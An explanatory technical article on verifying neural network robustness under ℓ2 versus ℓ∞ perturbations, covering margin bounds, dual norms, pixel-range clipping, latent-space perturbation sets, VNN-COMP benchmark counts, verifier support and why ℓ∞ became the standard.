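# Verifying neural networks against ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations: why ℓ2 has been studied less and what changes

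## What is verified, and how do the two norms differ?

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to show that a trained network behaves correctly on a whole set of inputs, including inputs that nobody has tested. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) identifies robustness as the most studied property, which means that a small change to an input should not change the network's answer. Ordinary image classifiers often lack robustness. A change too slight for a person to notice can make such a classifier give a wrong answer with high confidence, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. A proof of robustness rules out every adversarial example in the set it covers, including any that a search has failed to find.

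Such a proof needs an exact meaning for "small". Two measures are common. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single coordinate, such as the brightness of one pixel. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the old input and the new one. Verification tools have long worked better with ℓ∞. In November 2026, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues still described tight and scalable verification under ℓ2 as "a significant open challenge" in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*.

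### The margin problem

A classifier takes a vector x of n numbers and computes one score for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. The networks in this literature mostly alternate two steps, starting from x⁽⁰⁾ = x:

z⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾, then x⁽ᵏ⁾ = ReLU(z⁽ᵏ⁾)

The first step multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b. The second applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), to each entry, so negative values become zero and positive values stay the same. A neuron's preactivation is the value that enters its ReLU. The last layer has no ReLU, and its output is the vector of scores f(x).

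Now take a reference input x̂ of class i, and a perturbation set X, meaning all the altered versions of x̂ under consideration. For each other class j, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, write the question as a minimisation:

minimise c·f(x) over all x in X, where c = eᵢ − eⱼ

The vector c has a 1 in position i, a −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, so c·f(x) is the score of the correct class minus the score of class j. The minimum of c·f(x) over X is the robustness margin against class j. If the margin is positive for every incorrect class j, the network classifies every input in X correctly. A ten-class problem therefore requires nine minimisations per image.

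### What a verifier can and cannot conclude

A lower bound above zero on the minimum margin is enough to prove robustness, so a method doesn't have to compute the exact minimum. If the true minimum is 0.3, a lower bound of 0.1 proves that the input is robust. A lower bound of −0.5 is too loose to prove this, even though the input is robust. Albarghouthi calls this kind of test a one-sided check.

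A sound verifier reports "robust" only when that is true. A complete verifier is sound and, given enough time, also settles every case with a proof or a counterexample. ReLUs make complete verification slow. If a neuron's preactivation keeps the same sign over the whole perturbation set, the neuron is linear there, because the ReLU either leaves a positive value unchanged or outputs zero for a negative one. A neuron whose preactivation can have either sign is unstable, and a complete verifier may have to treat its two cases separately. Twenty unstable neurons allow about a million combinations of cases. Good bounds rule out most of them, but not always quickly enough.

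*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's annual competition, in which each instance consists of a network, a condition on the inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns none, and a wrong result loses 150. The organisers note that many verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, whereas computers run networks in floating point, so rounding can create or remove a counterexample very close to the decision boundary. Earlier editions tolerated small violations of the input condition, but the 2026 edition does not, because the tolerance enlarged the perturbation set and could make two contradictory results both count as correct.

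Researchers usually summarise results on many instances as verified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust at a given radius. They compare it with an upper bound from an attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps in the direction that lowers the margin while staying inside the set. The attack gives an upper bound because no sound verifier can prove robustness for an input that the attack has caused the network to misclassify. In one of the SDP-CROWN experiments, on a small digit classifier that Chiu and colleagues had trained to react weakly to input changes, the PGD upper bound was 84.5% of 200 images and the verifier proved 81.5%, which left six images that neither method settled.

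### A box and a ball

The ℓ∞ ball of radius ε contains every input in which no coordinate differs from x̂ by more than ε. Despite the name it is a box: a square in two dimensions, a cube in three. Each coordinate has its own allowance, and using one allowance up has no effect on the others. The ℓ2 ball of radius ρ contains every input with

(x₁ − x̂₁)² + … + (xₙ − x̂ₙ)² ≤ ρ²

In an ℓ2 ball of radius ρ, the squares of the changes to all coordinates must sum to at most ρ². If one pixel changes by 0.6ρ, the changes to the others can have a combined ℓ2 norm of at most 0.8ρ, and if it changes by ρ, the others cannot change at all. If all n pixels change by the same amount, each can change by at most ρ/√n. The ℓ2 ball therefore has no per-pixel limit that every pixel can reach at once. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) makes this point when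 it restricts its per-pixel analysis to ℓ∞.

Albarghouthi illustrates the difference with a handwritten 7. Turning one black pixel fully white moves the image a distance of 1 under either norm. But the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 contains the all-black and all-white images, neither of which is a 7, while the ℓ2 ball of radius 1 allows large changes in only a few pixels.

Each shape fits inside a suitably scaled copy of the other:

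ℓ∞ ball of radius ρ/√n ⊆ ℓ2 ball of radius ρ ⊆ ℓ∞ ball of radius ρ

The first inclusion holds because the square of each of the n coordinate changes is at most ρ²/n, so the squares add up to at most ρ². The second holds because no coordinate can change by more than the ℓ2 length of the whole perturbation. Both inclusions are tight, because the corners of the inner box lie on the surface of the ball and the ball touches every face of the outer box.

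At a corner of the outer box, every coordinate has changed by ρ, so the corner is √n·ρ from the centre, which is √n times the ball's radius. For the 28×28 images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, n is 784 and the factor is 28. For the 32×32 colour images of CIFAR-10, n is 3,072 and the factor is about 55. The ball fills 79% of the box in two dimensions but only a quarter of one per cent in ten, and at the size of these images nearly all of the box lies outside the ball.

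Because of these inclusions, a proof for the outer box also holds for the ball, and a proof for the ball also holds for the inner box. A counterexample at a corner of the outer box, however, lies far outside the ball, so it does not disprove the property there. The same radius can allow very different amounts of change under the two norms, so published radii need to be converted before they are compared.

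### The worst case of a linear function

How far can a linear function w·x fall below its value at the reference input? Over a box, each coordinate contributes separately. Where wᵢ is positive, the worst choice is to lower xᵢ by ε, and where it is negative, to raise xᵢ by ε. Either way the function loses ε|wᵢ|, and the losses add up:

minimum over the ℓ∞ ball = w·x̂ − ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ = |w₁| + … + |wₙ|

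Over a ball, the best use of a limited length is to move straight against w. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that w·δ is never below −‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂, and the change δ = −ρw/‖w‖₂ attains that value when ‖δ‖₂ = ρ. So

minimum over the ℓ2 ball = w·x̂ − ρ‖w‖₂

In both cases, the dual norm of a linear function's coefficients measures how much the function can change over the ball. The dual norm is ℓ1 for an ℓ∞ ball and ℓ2 for an ℓ2 ball. *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2020) can minimise a linear function over either ball within the same algorithm. For an ℓ∞ ball, it picks the lower or upper bound of each coordinate according to the sign of that coordinate's cost. For an ℓ2 ball, it picks the boundary point in the direction opposite the cost vector.

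A two-pixel example shows the rule at work. Let a linear classifier give class A the score 3x₁ + 1.1 and class B the score 4x₂. The margin of A over B is 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 1.1, so w = (3, −4), ‖w‖₁ = 7 and ‖w‖₂ = 5. At the reference input (0.5, 0.5) the margin is 0.6. With radius 0.1 under each norm:

| | ℓ∞ ball | ℓ2 ball |
|---|---|---|
| Worst input | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.44, 0.58) |
| Loss of margin | 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 |
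| Margin there | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Robust? | no | yes |
| Radius at which the margin reaches zero | 0.6/7 ≈ 0.086 | 0.6/5 = 0.12 |

The verdicts differ because the ℓ∞ box is larger than the ℓ2 ball of the same radius, but one pass over the weights gives the exact answer for both norms. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) uses the same dual-norm argument to derive a robustness guarantee for general differentiable classifiers, which is exact for linear ones. At equal radius, the two losses are equal when w has a single non-zero entry and differ by a factor of √n, the maximum, when all entries have the same size.

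### The valid pixel range

Pixel brightness usually runs from 0 to 1, and a vector with entries outside that range is not an image. Such vectors are easy to exclude from the perturbation set under ℓ∞, because the intersection of two boxes is also a box. Coordinate i then runs from max(0, x̂ᵢ − ε) to min(1, x̂ᵢ + ε). The sides of the new box may differ in length and x̂ may not be at its centre, but there is still a formula for the minimum of a linear function with weights w₁, …, wₙ. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) gives it for a box with half-width εᵢ in coordinate i, as the function's value at the centre of the box minus (|w₁|ε₁ + … + |wₙ|εₙ).

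An ℓ2 ball cut by the box of valid pixel values is generally neither a ball nor a box. If the reference input in the example moves to (0, 0.125), the margin is still 0.6, but the first pixel is already black and cannot get darker. Under ℓ∞ the loss in margin drops from 0.7 to 0.4, because the first pixel's allowance cannot be used. Under ℓ2 it drops only from 0.5 to 0.4, because the second pixel can use the part of the budget that the first cannot.

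In general, the minimising change under ℓ2 moves each coordinate by −λwᵢ, stopping if it reaches 0 or 1. The length of the change never shrinks as λ grows, so a one-dimensional search finds the λ at which the length equals ρ. If every coordinate with nonzero wᵢ reaches its limit first, the minimiser is the point where all of them are at their limits. Rauber and Bethge (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, solve this equation exactly in order to scale noise to a chosen length. The squared length is a sum of terms that grow in proportion to λ² and stay constant once their coordinates reach their limits, so it is enough to sort the values of λ at which this happens and find the segment that contains the solution.

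Hein and Andriushchenko had earlier solved the converse problem of finding the smallest valid change that moves an input across a linear classifier's decision boundary. Their method takes time proportional to n log n, only slightly more than reading the input. Even the ℓ∞ case of this problem requires sorting.

A verifier can also ignore the pixel range. The result is still sound, because a proof for the whole ball covers the part that contains real images, but the guaranteed distance can be smaller. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, found that including the range raised their guaranteed distances by 20% on average.

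### Where the difficulty starts

Verifying a linear model against ℓ2 perturbations therefore requires at most a sort. ReLUs make verification harder. If 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 1.1 is the preactivation of a first-layer neuron, then at the original reference input (0.5, 0.5) and radius 0.1, the same arithmetic as before gives a range of −0.1 to 1.3 over the box and 0.1 to 1.1 over the ball. The neuron is therefore unstable over the box but always active over the ball.

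If every neuron is stable, the network is a single linear function plus a constant on the whole perturbation set, and the dual-norm formula gives the exact margin under either norm. Croce and colleagues used this fact to build a guarantee. Around any typical input there is a region in which no ReLU switches, and the formula gives the distance to each wall of that region and to each decision boundary of the linear function inside it. If the nearest decision boundary is closer than the nearest wall, its distance is the exact size of the smallest adversarial change. Otherwise, the distance to the nearest wall is only a lower bound on that size. The method works for all ℓp norms, but Croce and colleagues found that the regions in normally trained networks were too small to give meaningful guarantees. When they trained networks specially to enlarge the regions, the method gave the exact answer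 for up to 99% of test points, depending on the dataset.

On ordinary networks at useful radii, many neurons are unstable at once and a verifier has to bound them together, so the shape of the perturbation set matters. For example, if two neurons have preactivations x₁ and x₂, both can reach their maximum at the same input in the ℓ∞ box, but in the ℓ2 ball one must be at its reference value when the other is at its maximum. Bound propagation, the fast method behind most leading verifiers, builds its ReLU bounds from a separate range for each neuron, and these ranges don't capture this dependence.

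## Which perturbations does an ℓ2 ball describe well?

A robustness proof is useful only if the perturbation set resembles the changes that a network's inputs will undergo in use. An ℓ2 ball suits errors whose total squared size is limited, while an ℓ∞ box suits errors that arise separately in each coordinate.

### Separate tolerances and shared budgets

An ℓ∞ ball describes rounding error better than an ℓ2 ball does. A camera with 8-bit output rounds each brightness to one of 256 levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, every stored value is then within 1/510 of the true one, and each value is rounded separately, so the possible true images fill an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1/510, about 0.002. To cover the same images, an ℓ2 ball around a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, needs a radius of √3,072/510, about 0.109. That is more than 24/255 (0.094), the radius at which Chiu and colleagues tested five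 of their nine CIFAR-10 networks in November 2026. A box also suits readings from several instruments with individual tolerances, because each error has its own bound.

The ℓ2 ball better describes changes concentrated in a few places. Turning k black pixels white moves an image a distance of √k, so an ℓ2 radius of 2 allows four such flips, or a change of about 0.07 in every pixel of an MNIST digit. Chiu and Zhang (2023) chose ℓ2 for a case study in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* because, at large radii, concentrated changes give altered digits that still look like members of the dataset.

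In one experiment, researchers took a handwritten 1, for which the classifier's second choice was 7, and tried to prove that no change within a given ℓ2 radius would make the classifier prefer 7. The proof succeeded at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.7, but at 2.0 an attack fooled the classifier. The attacked images at 0.5 and 1.0 looked much like the original, but those at 1.7 and 2.0 had begun to look like a 7, so it is less clear that the classifier should still answer 1 at those radii. An ℓ2 ball also doesn't exactly describe changes to only a few pixels, since it includes faint changes spread over the whole image.

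### Uncertainty about a physical state

Some networks control machines, and their input is an estimate of a physical state. Suppose that a vehicle's software estimates the distance to an obstacle with a standard deviation of 2 metres, and the closing speed with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per second. If the errors are Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ, the most probable states x around the estimate x̂ form an ellipsoid:

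(x − x̂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − x̂) ≤ r²

For two quantities, the ellipsoid with r = 2.45 contains 95% of the probability. An ellipsoid is an ℓ2 ball in different coordinates. If we factor Σ as LLᵀ and write x = x̂ + Lu, the condition becomes ‖u‖₂ ≤ r. The network's first layer, Wx + b, becomes (WL)u + (Wx̂ + b), so a verifier for ℓ2 balls can handle the ellipsoid once we fold L into the weights.

The shape can matter a great deal. Take the linear quantity "distance minus four times speed", and ask how far it can fall below its estimated value:

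| Set of possible states | Largest fall |
|---|---|
| Box around the 95% ellipsoid | 9.8 |
| Ellipsoid, errors uncorrelated | 6.9 |
| Ellipsoid, errors with correlation 0.9 | 2.2 |

When the errors are correlated, the estimates of both quantities tend to be too high together or too low together, and the two errors largely cancel. The box includes combinations that are very unlikely under the estimator. If only a separate range for each sensor is known, however, the box is the right set, and the ellipsoid would leave out possible states. The proof also doesn't cover the 5% of the probability that lies outside the ellipsoid.

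### Word embeddings

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, first turns each word or word fragment into a vector called an embedding. A single coordinate of an embedding usually has no meaning of its own, unlike the brightness of a pixel. Rotating the axes changes an ℓ∞ box but not an ℓ2 ball, which is a reason to prefer the ball for embeddings.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, let the embeddings of one or two words in a sentence move within an ℓp ball and computed a radius within which a classifier's predicted sentiment could not change. Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*, used sets called multi-norm zonotopes to certify deeper transformers against the same perturbations. They also certified robustness to replacing words with synonyms.

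Synonym replacement needs separate treatment because text is discrete. Almost no point in an embedding ball corresponds to a word, and a ball large enough to reach a word's synonyms may also reach words with other meanings. An embedding radius measures how stable the network is around a sentence, but it doesn't directly give the number of safe edits.

### How lighting or blur becomes an ℓ2 problem

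A new lamp or a blurred lens changes most pixels at once, by amounts that depend on the scene. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learn such changes from examples. With their construction, a semantic change (one that a person would describe in words, such as "darker" or "foggier") becomes an ℓ2 problem in five steps:

1. Collect pairs of images in which one is an altered version of the other, such as the same room under two lights.
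2. Train a conditional variational autoencoder on the pairs. Its encoder compresses the alteration into a latent vector z. Its generator g takes z and the original image x and produces the altered image g(z, x).
3. Write z = μ + σ⊙u, where the network computes the centre μ and the scales σ from x, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Restrict u to the ball ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε.
4. Encode real altered images that were not in the training set, and use the lengths of their vectors u to choose ε.
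5. Feed the generator's output to the classifier f. With x fixed, the combination is one network whose only input is u.

The margin problem then has the same form as before, with a different input:

minimise c·f(g(μ + σ⊙u, x)) over ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε

If the generator and the classifier are both ReLU networks, their composition is also a ReLU network, so existing verification theory applies to it.

The ball is a natural choice because training pushes the latent vectors towards a Gaussian distribution, whose density at u depends only on ‖u‖₂. A ball therefore holds the most probable alterations, and a box of the same radius would add corners that are improbable under the model. The latent space is also small. Wong and Kolter's lighting model uses 256 latent numbers for a colour image of 125×187 pixels, which has about 70,000 values. The factor √n by which a box's corners extend beyond the ball therefore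 falls from about 265 to 16. However, the verifier has to bound every layer of the generator as well as the classifier.

### Results in latent space

Wong and Kolter trained a generator on twelve corruptions of CIFAR-10 images, including fog, snow, motion blur and JPEG compression, all at the highest severity. A ball of radius 5 in the generator's latent space contained all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression, but left out frost, fog, snow and glass blur.

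They used randomised smoothing instead of running a verifier on the combined network. Randomised smoothing classifies many randomly perturbed copies of an input and derives a guarantee from the vote. They added the noise to the latent vector, and each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Half of the real corruptions had latent vectors no longer than 3.9. At that radius, the method certified 15.3% of test images with moderate noise and 39.4% with heavier noise. The heavier noise also lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.0% to 86.7%. At radius 10.2, which covers three quarters of the corruptions, the method certified no test images.

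Lighting was harder. The task was to label each pixel with its material, such as fabric or plastic, in scenes photographed under 25 lighting conditions. The smoothed model labelled 30.7% of pixels correctly under changed lighting, and the certificates covered 12.4% of pixels at latent radius 7.35, the median length for real lighting changes. For those pixels, the guarantees apply to half of the observed lighting changes, but the model is weak overall.

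Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, give another ℓ2 guarantee that involves a generative model, but their ball is in pixel space and there is no classifier. They bound how far a change to the input can move the autoencoder's reconstruction. The bound uses Lipschitz constants, which cap how much a network's output can change per unit of change in its input. Let a be the constant of the decoder (the part that rebuilds the image), b that of the encoder's mean, and s the length of the encoder's vector of standard deviations, held fixed. With probability above p, the reconstruction moves by at most r for every input change shorter than

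√((1 − p)(r/a)² − 4s²) / b

With a = b = 1, s = 0.1, r = 2 and p = 0.5, the guaranteed input radius is 1.4. The formula applies to every input and uses only quantities the designer can set before training.

Other researchers have verified a generator and a second network together, though not with a method designed for ℓ2 balls. In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) join a decoder to a driving controller and verify the combined network with α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound. Their latent sets are polytopes (regions with flat faces) built from the latent vectors of images that call for the same steering action. To cover brightness changes, rotation and motion blur, they retrain the autoencoder on images altered in those ways.

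*Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (2021) allows any ℓp ball around part of a latent code, but bounds each neuron with an interval, which discards the ball's shape after the first layer. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) bounds an autoencoder's reconstruction error under ℓ∞ changes to the latent code.

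This record matters because latent-space robustness is one of the main reasons researchers give for improving ℓ2 verifiers. The SDP-CROWN paper by Chiu and colleagues says that semantic perturbations are commonly modelled as ℓ2 changes passed through generative layers, citing Wong and Kolter, and Barrett and colleagues. The November 2026 paper by Chiu and colleagues calls Euclidean geometry "the natural model" for latent perturbations. That argument is sound for a Gaussian latent space, but neither of the cited works runs a deterministic verifier on a generator and classifier, and the experiments in the November paper all use balls in pixel space. How well the new ℓ2 verifiers would handle a generator's extra layers is still untested.

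### The objection from perception

Two images can be close in any ℓp norm and look different, or far apart and look alike. Haze shows the second case. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, model it by blending each pixel x with a haze colour C:

x′ = (1 − t)x + tC, with t between 0 and 1

If every value in a CIFAR-sized image differs from the haze colour by 0.5, a light haze of t = 0.1 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 2.8. That is about thirty times the radius 24/255, though a driver would barely notice the change.

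Paterson and colleagues also found that a norm can rank networks wrongly for this purpose. They compared two small traffic-sign classifiers by the smallest change that made each one fail. On one sign, the first classifier failed at a smaller ℓ∞ change than the second (0.002 against 0.006) but withstood more haze (up to t = 0.623 against 0.525). On another sign, both failed at an ℓ∞ change of 0.002, but one tolerated twice as much haze as the other. The comparison did not include ℓ2, though haze spreads over nearly the whole image, unlike the concentrated changes that ℓ2 describes well. Paterson and colleagues still consider norms useful where a small numerical change has a physical meaning, as with the speed and course inputs of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

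Real attackers don't limit themselves to perturbations inside a norm ball either. Wong and Kolter point to graffiti on traffic signs and glasses that defeat face recognition, neither of which is easy to describe with equations. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024) report in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* that, for natural corruptions, researchers usually rely on benchmark tests instead of proofs.

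Training against pixel balls gives some robustness to learned corruptions. Wong and Kolter attacked several CIFAR-10 classifiers with their learned corruptions at latent radius 3.9. An ordinary classifier kept 17.8% accuracy, one trained against ℓ2 attacks 48.1%, one trained against ℓ∞ attacks 50.7%, and one trained on the learned corruptions 66.1%. The classifiers also differed in their training data, so the small gap between the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ results means little. These accuracies come from attacks rather than proofs, but they suggest that neither pixel norm describes blur and weather well.

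### Balls as building blocks

The usual reply is that a ball can describe the input to a layer that produces the image, even if it doesn't describe the image itself. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) adds such layers in front of a classifier so that existing ℓp verifiers can handle semantic changes. Haze is a simple case, because the formula above is a linear layer with the single input t. In one dimension a ball and a box are both intervals, so the norm makes no difference. It does matter if we add a second input, such as a brightness shift. A box allows the heaviest haze together with the largest shift, while a ball allows less of one as the other increases. The right choice depends on whether heavy haze and large shifts tend to occur together.

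With a learned generator, the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. *Generate and Verify* (2020), which checks perception networks through a learned decoder, describes correctness as "modulo the learned decoder". Wong and Kolter measured how closely their set came to real corrupted images and found an average error of 0.005. If this is a mean squared error on the 0-to-1 scale, it corresponds to an ℓ2 distance of about 3.9 over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. A verifier could cover the gap by allowing a pixel-space ball around each generated image, but the ball's radius would have to be about forty times 24/255.

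## How large is the gap in research, and how did it arise?

The annual competition, VNN-COMP, is the most convenient place to measure the gap. Universities and companies propose its benchmarks, developers prepare their tools for them, and the organisers publish descriptions of both. The competition therefore shows which problems the developers of the best tools spend their time on, although several papers on ℓ2 verification use networks that never appeared in it.

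### Counting the benchmarks

In 2025 the competition scored 25 benchmarks, each a set of related instances. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reproduce the proposers' own descriptions of 22 of them. Sorted by the shape of the input set, the benchmarks fall out like this:

| Input set, in the proposers' words | Benchmarks | Number |
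|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ ball, by name | ViT, VGGNet16, Traffic Signs Recognition | 3 |
| Ranges, bounds or boxes | cGAN, NN4Sys, LinearizeNN, Collins RUL CNN, MetaRoom, cersyve, TLL Verify Bench, safeNLP, SAT ReLU | 9 |
| ℓ2 ball, by name | none | 0 |
| Something else | LSNC-ReLU, Dist Shift | 2 |
| Shape not stated | ml4acopf, CIFAR100, TinyImageNet, Yolo, SoundnessBench, Relusplitter, ACAS Xu, CORA | 8 |
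| No description | Collins Aerospace, CCTSDB, MalBeWare | 3 |

So at least 12 of the 25 use boxes, and none is known to use an ℓ2 ball. The actual number that use boxes is higher. For example, the ACAS Xu properties are ranges for five quantities, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, and Relusplitter reuses some of these properties.

Either of the two odd cases could involve an ℓ2 ball. One of them, LSNC-ReLU, comes from control theory. Its proposers want to show that a controller brings a drone to rest, using a Lyapunov function V, which must decrease as the system settles. Their input sets are rings of the form c₁ < V(x) < c₂. If V were quadratic, its level sets would be ellipsoids, which are ℓ2 balls in other coordinates. However, the proposers state that ReLU is the only nonlinearity in the network, so if the network computes V, as it presumably does, the rings have flat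 sides.

Dist Shift joins an image generator to a digit classifier and lets the generator's latent code vary within "a ball", much like Wong and Kolter's construction. Its proposers don't name the norm, but they develop Marabou, a verifier built around linear constraints, so a box is more likely. Even if the set is Euclidean, the norm can't matter much, because only eight of the network's 792 inputs vary. The other 784 are the pixels of a fixed image. In eight dimensions, the corners of a box are only 2.8 times as far from the center as the surface of a ball of the same radius.

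The 2026 edition, whose results the organisers presented in Lisbon on 24 July, kept all 25 benchmarks and added five. Ladner and colleagues describe one of the new benchmarks, which has 60 ℓ∞ instances at radii of 1/255, 2/255 and 8/255, on image classifiers trained for provable robustness. The proposer had first run α,β-CROWN, the winning tool, on 60,000 such problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and it ran out of time on 2,994. ℓ∞ verification is therefore also unfinished, and people are still contributing hard problems.

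The organisers had no descriptions of the other four new benchmarks when they published their report. Two are variants of ACAS Xu, and a third has "multimodal" in its name. The fourth is called adaptive_cruise_control_non_linear, so its input set could be curved, but "non_linear" could just as well refer to the outputs. Even if all four used ℓ2 balls, they would account for only 200 of the 3,618 instances (less than 6%).

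### Which tools accept a ball

*Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2020) reported "relatively little work on the ℓ2 norm" and noted that many of the verifiers that scaled best did not support it. It divided the existing ℓ2 methods into slow exact ones and fast approximate ones. For example, an exact method that passes the network to a mixed-integer solver gave no answer for any of 100 test images within two minutes per image, on a digit classifier with six hidden layers of only 20 neurons each.

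Support for ℓ2 is better in 2026, at least in the leading tool. α,β-CROWN won the competition in both 2025 and 2026. It uses bound propagation, which can handle an ℓ2 ball with almost no extra work, because its last step minimises a linear function over the input set and the dual-norm formula does that for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls. In a November 2026 paper, Chiu and colleagues write this step for every ℓp norm and analyse how α-CROWN behaves on ℓ2 balls. auto_LiRPA, the library underneath α,β-CROWN, even has a rule for ℓ0, which counts the changed pixels.

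There is less evidence about the other tools. Thirteen teams described their tools for the 2026 report, and none of the descriptions mentions ℓ2. A tool may support ℓ2 without its developers saying so in a competition that doesn't require it. But six of the thirteen (Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, CORA, n2v and nnenum) use zonotopes or star sets, which have flat faces and so can't represent an ℓ2 ball exactly. A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own coefficient between −1 and 1. In a star set, the coefficients obey linear inequalities instead. To support ℓ2, the developers would have to enclose the ball in one of these shapes or extend the representation, as Bonaert and colleagues did for transformers with their multi-norm zonotopes.

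Support for ℓ2 is also a weak test of a tool, because the tool may accept an ℓ2 problem and then fail to prove anything. Chiu and colleagues write that tight ℓ2 verification "is currently restricted to Lipschitz-regularized networks", meaning networks trained to have small Lipschitz constants. Semidefinite relaxations give tighter ℓ2 bounds on other networks, but according to Chiu and colleagues they require too much computation beyond about 10,000 neurons, while bound propagation handles millions. This difference in network size, a factor of a hundred or more, is probably a better measure of the gap than any list of supported norms.

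### Attacks and standard radii

ℓ∞ became the usual choice in verification even though most early attacks used ℓ2 and the verification of image classifiers developed partly in response to adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues, who described adversarial examples in 2013, looked for the smallest change, measured in ℓ2, that would produce a chosen wrong answer. DeepFool, an attack from 2015, replaces the classifier with a linear approximation, steps to the nearest decision boundary and repeats, normally using ℓ2 distance. Carlini and Wagner published attacks for ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ in 2016, and their ℓ2 attack became a standard test of new defences.

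ℓ∞ came in with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published in 2014. It changes every pixel by the same amount:

δ = ε · sign(g), where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input

In the two-pixel classifier used earlier, whose margin is 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 1.1, the loss gradient g points in the direction (−3, 4). From the reference input (0.5, 0.5), FGSM with ε = 0.1 moves to (0.4, 0.6), the worst point of the box. The Euclidean step δ = ρg/‖g‖₂ with ρ = 0.1 moves to (0.44, 0.58), the worst point of the ball. Both steps require one gradient computation, so ℓ∞ had no advantage in speed.

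A likelier reason for its lasting influence is that FGSM starts from a fixed radius. Szegedy and colleagues, DeepFool, and Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack all search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, which gives a different distance for each image. In 2017 Madry and colleagues built a training method on the fixed-radius approach. Each step uses a PGD attack to search for the worst input in the ball, then trains the network on that input. Their main experiments used ℓ∞ radii of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, which other researchers adopted as common targets. Verifiers also need a radius, and researchers working on ℓ∞ verification could use these.

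The sequence of attacks is documented, but its effect on verification is an inference. The benchmarks give this inference some support. The networks in the ViT benchmark were trained mainly with PGD at radii of 2/255 and 1/255, and the instances test them at 1/255. The new ℓ∞ benchmark of 2026 sets the radius for each network based on its training. It makes little sense to verify a network for a different norm or radius than the one it was trained for.

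This explains only part of the count, though. The nine benchmarks with ranges take their boxes from sources such as sensor readings, camera positions, database lookups and the states of control systems, not from attacks on images. An aircraft's speed, for example, has lower and upper limits that have nothing to do with adversarial examples.

### Solvers built for linear constraints

Early verifiers borrowed machinery that already existed, and nearly all of it takes a box directly. Interval analysis carries a lower and an upper limit for each number through the network, and an ℓ∞ ball is already a list of such limits. The simplex method solves optimisation problems with linear constraints. Reluplex, the 2017 verifier that introduced the ACAS Xu properties, extended it with a rule for ReLUs. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine logical case analysis with arithmetic, most efficiently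 when the arithmetic is linear. Mixed-integer linear programming adds whole-number variables, which can record whether each ReLU is on or off. For all of these, a box is just 2n linear inequalities:

x̂ᵢ − ε ≤ xᵢ ≤ x̂ᵢ + ε, for each coordinate i

A single quadratic inequality defines an ℓ2 ball, but in two or more dimensions no finite list of linear inequalities describes it exactly.

Researchers who built ℓ2 verifiers say themselves that existing techniques suit ℓ2 less well than ℓ∞, which makes this the best documented of the historical explanations. Fromherz and colleagues name two obstacles. First, constraint solving needs a nonlinear objective under ℓ2, because finding the nearest counterexample means minimising a sum of squares. Second, interval bounds are less effective than under ℓ∞. Chiu and colleagues describe bound propagation as designed primarily for ℓ∞.

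The safeNLP benchmark is an example of how convenience can determine the shape of a perturbation set. It turns each sentence into a vector of 30 numbers, generates variations of the sentence that keep its meaning, and takes the smallest box that contains all their vectors. The benchmark's description notes that such boxes need little computation and fit the data better than cubes of a fixed size. It doesn't consider balls, although there is a case for preferring them in embedding spaces.

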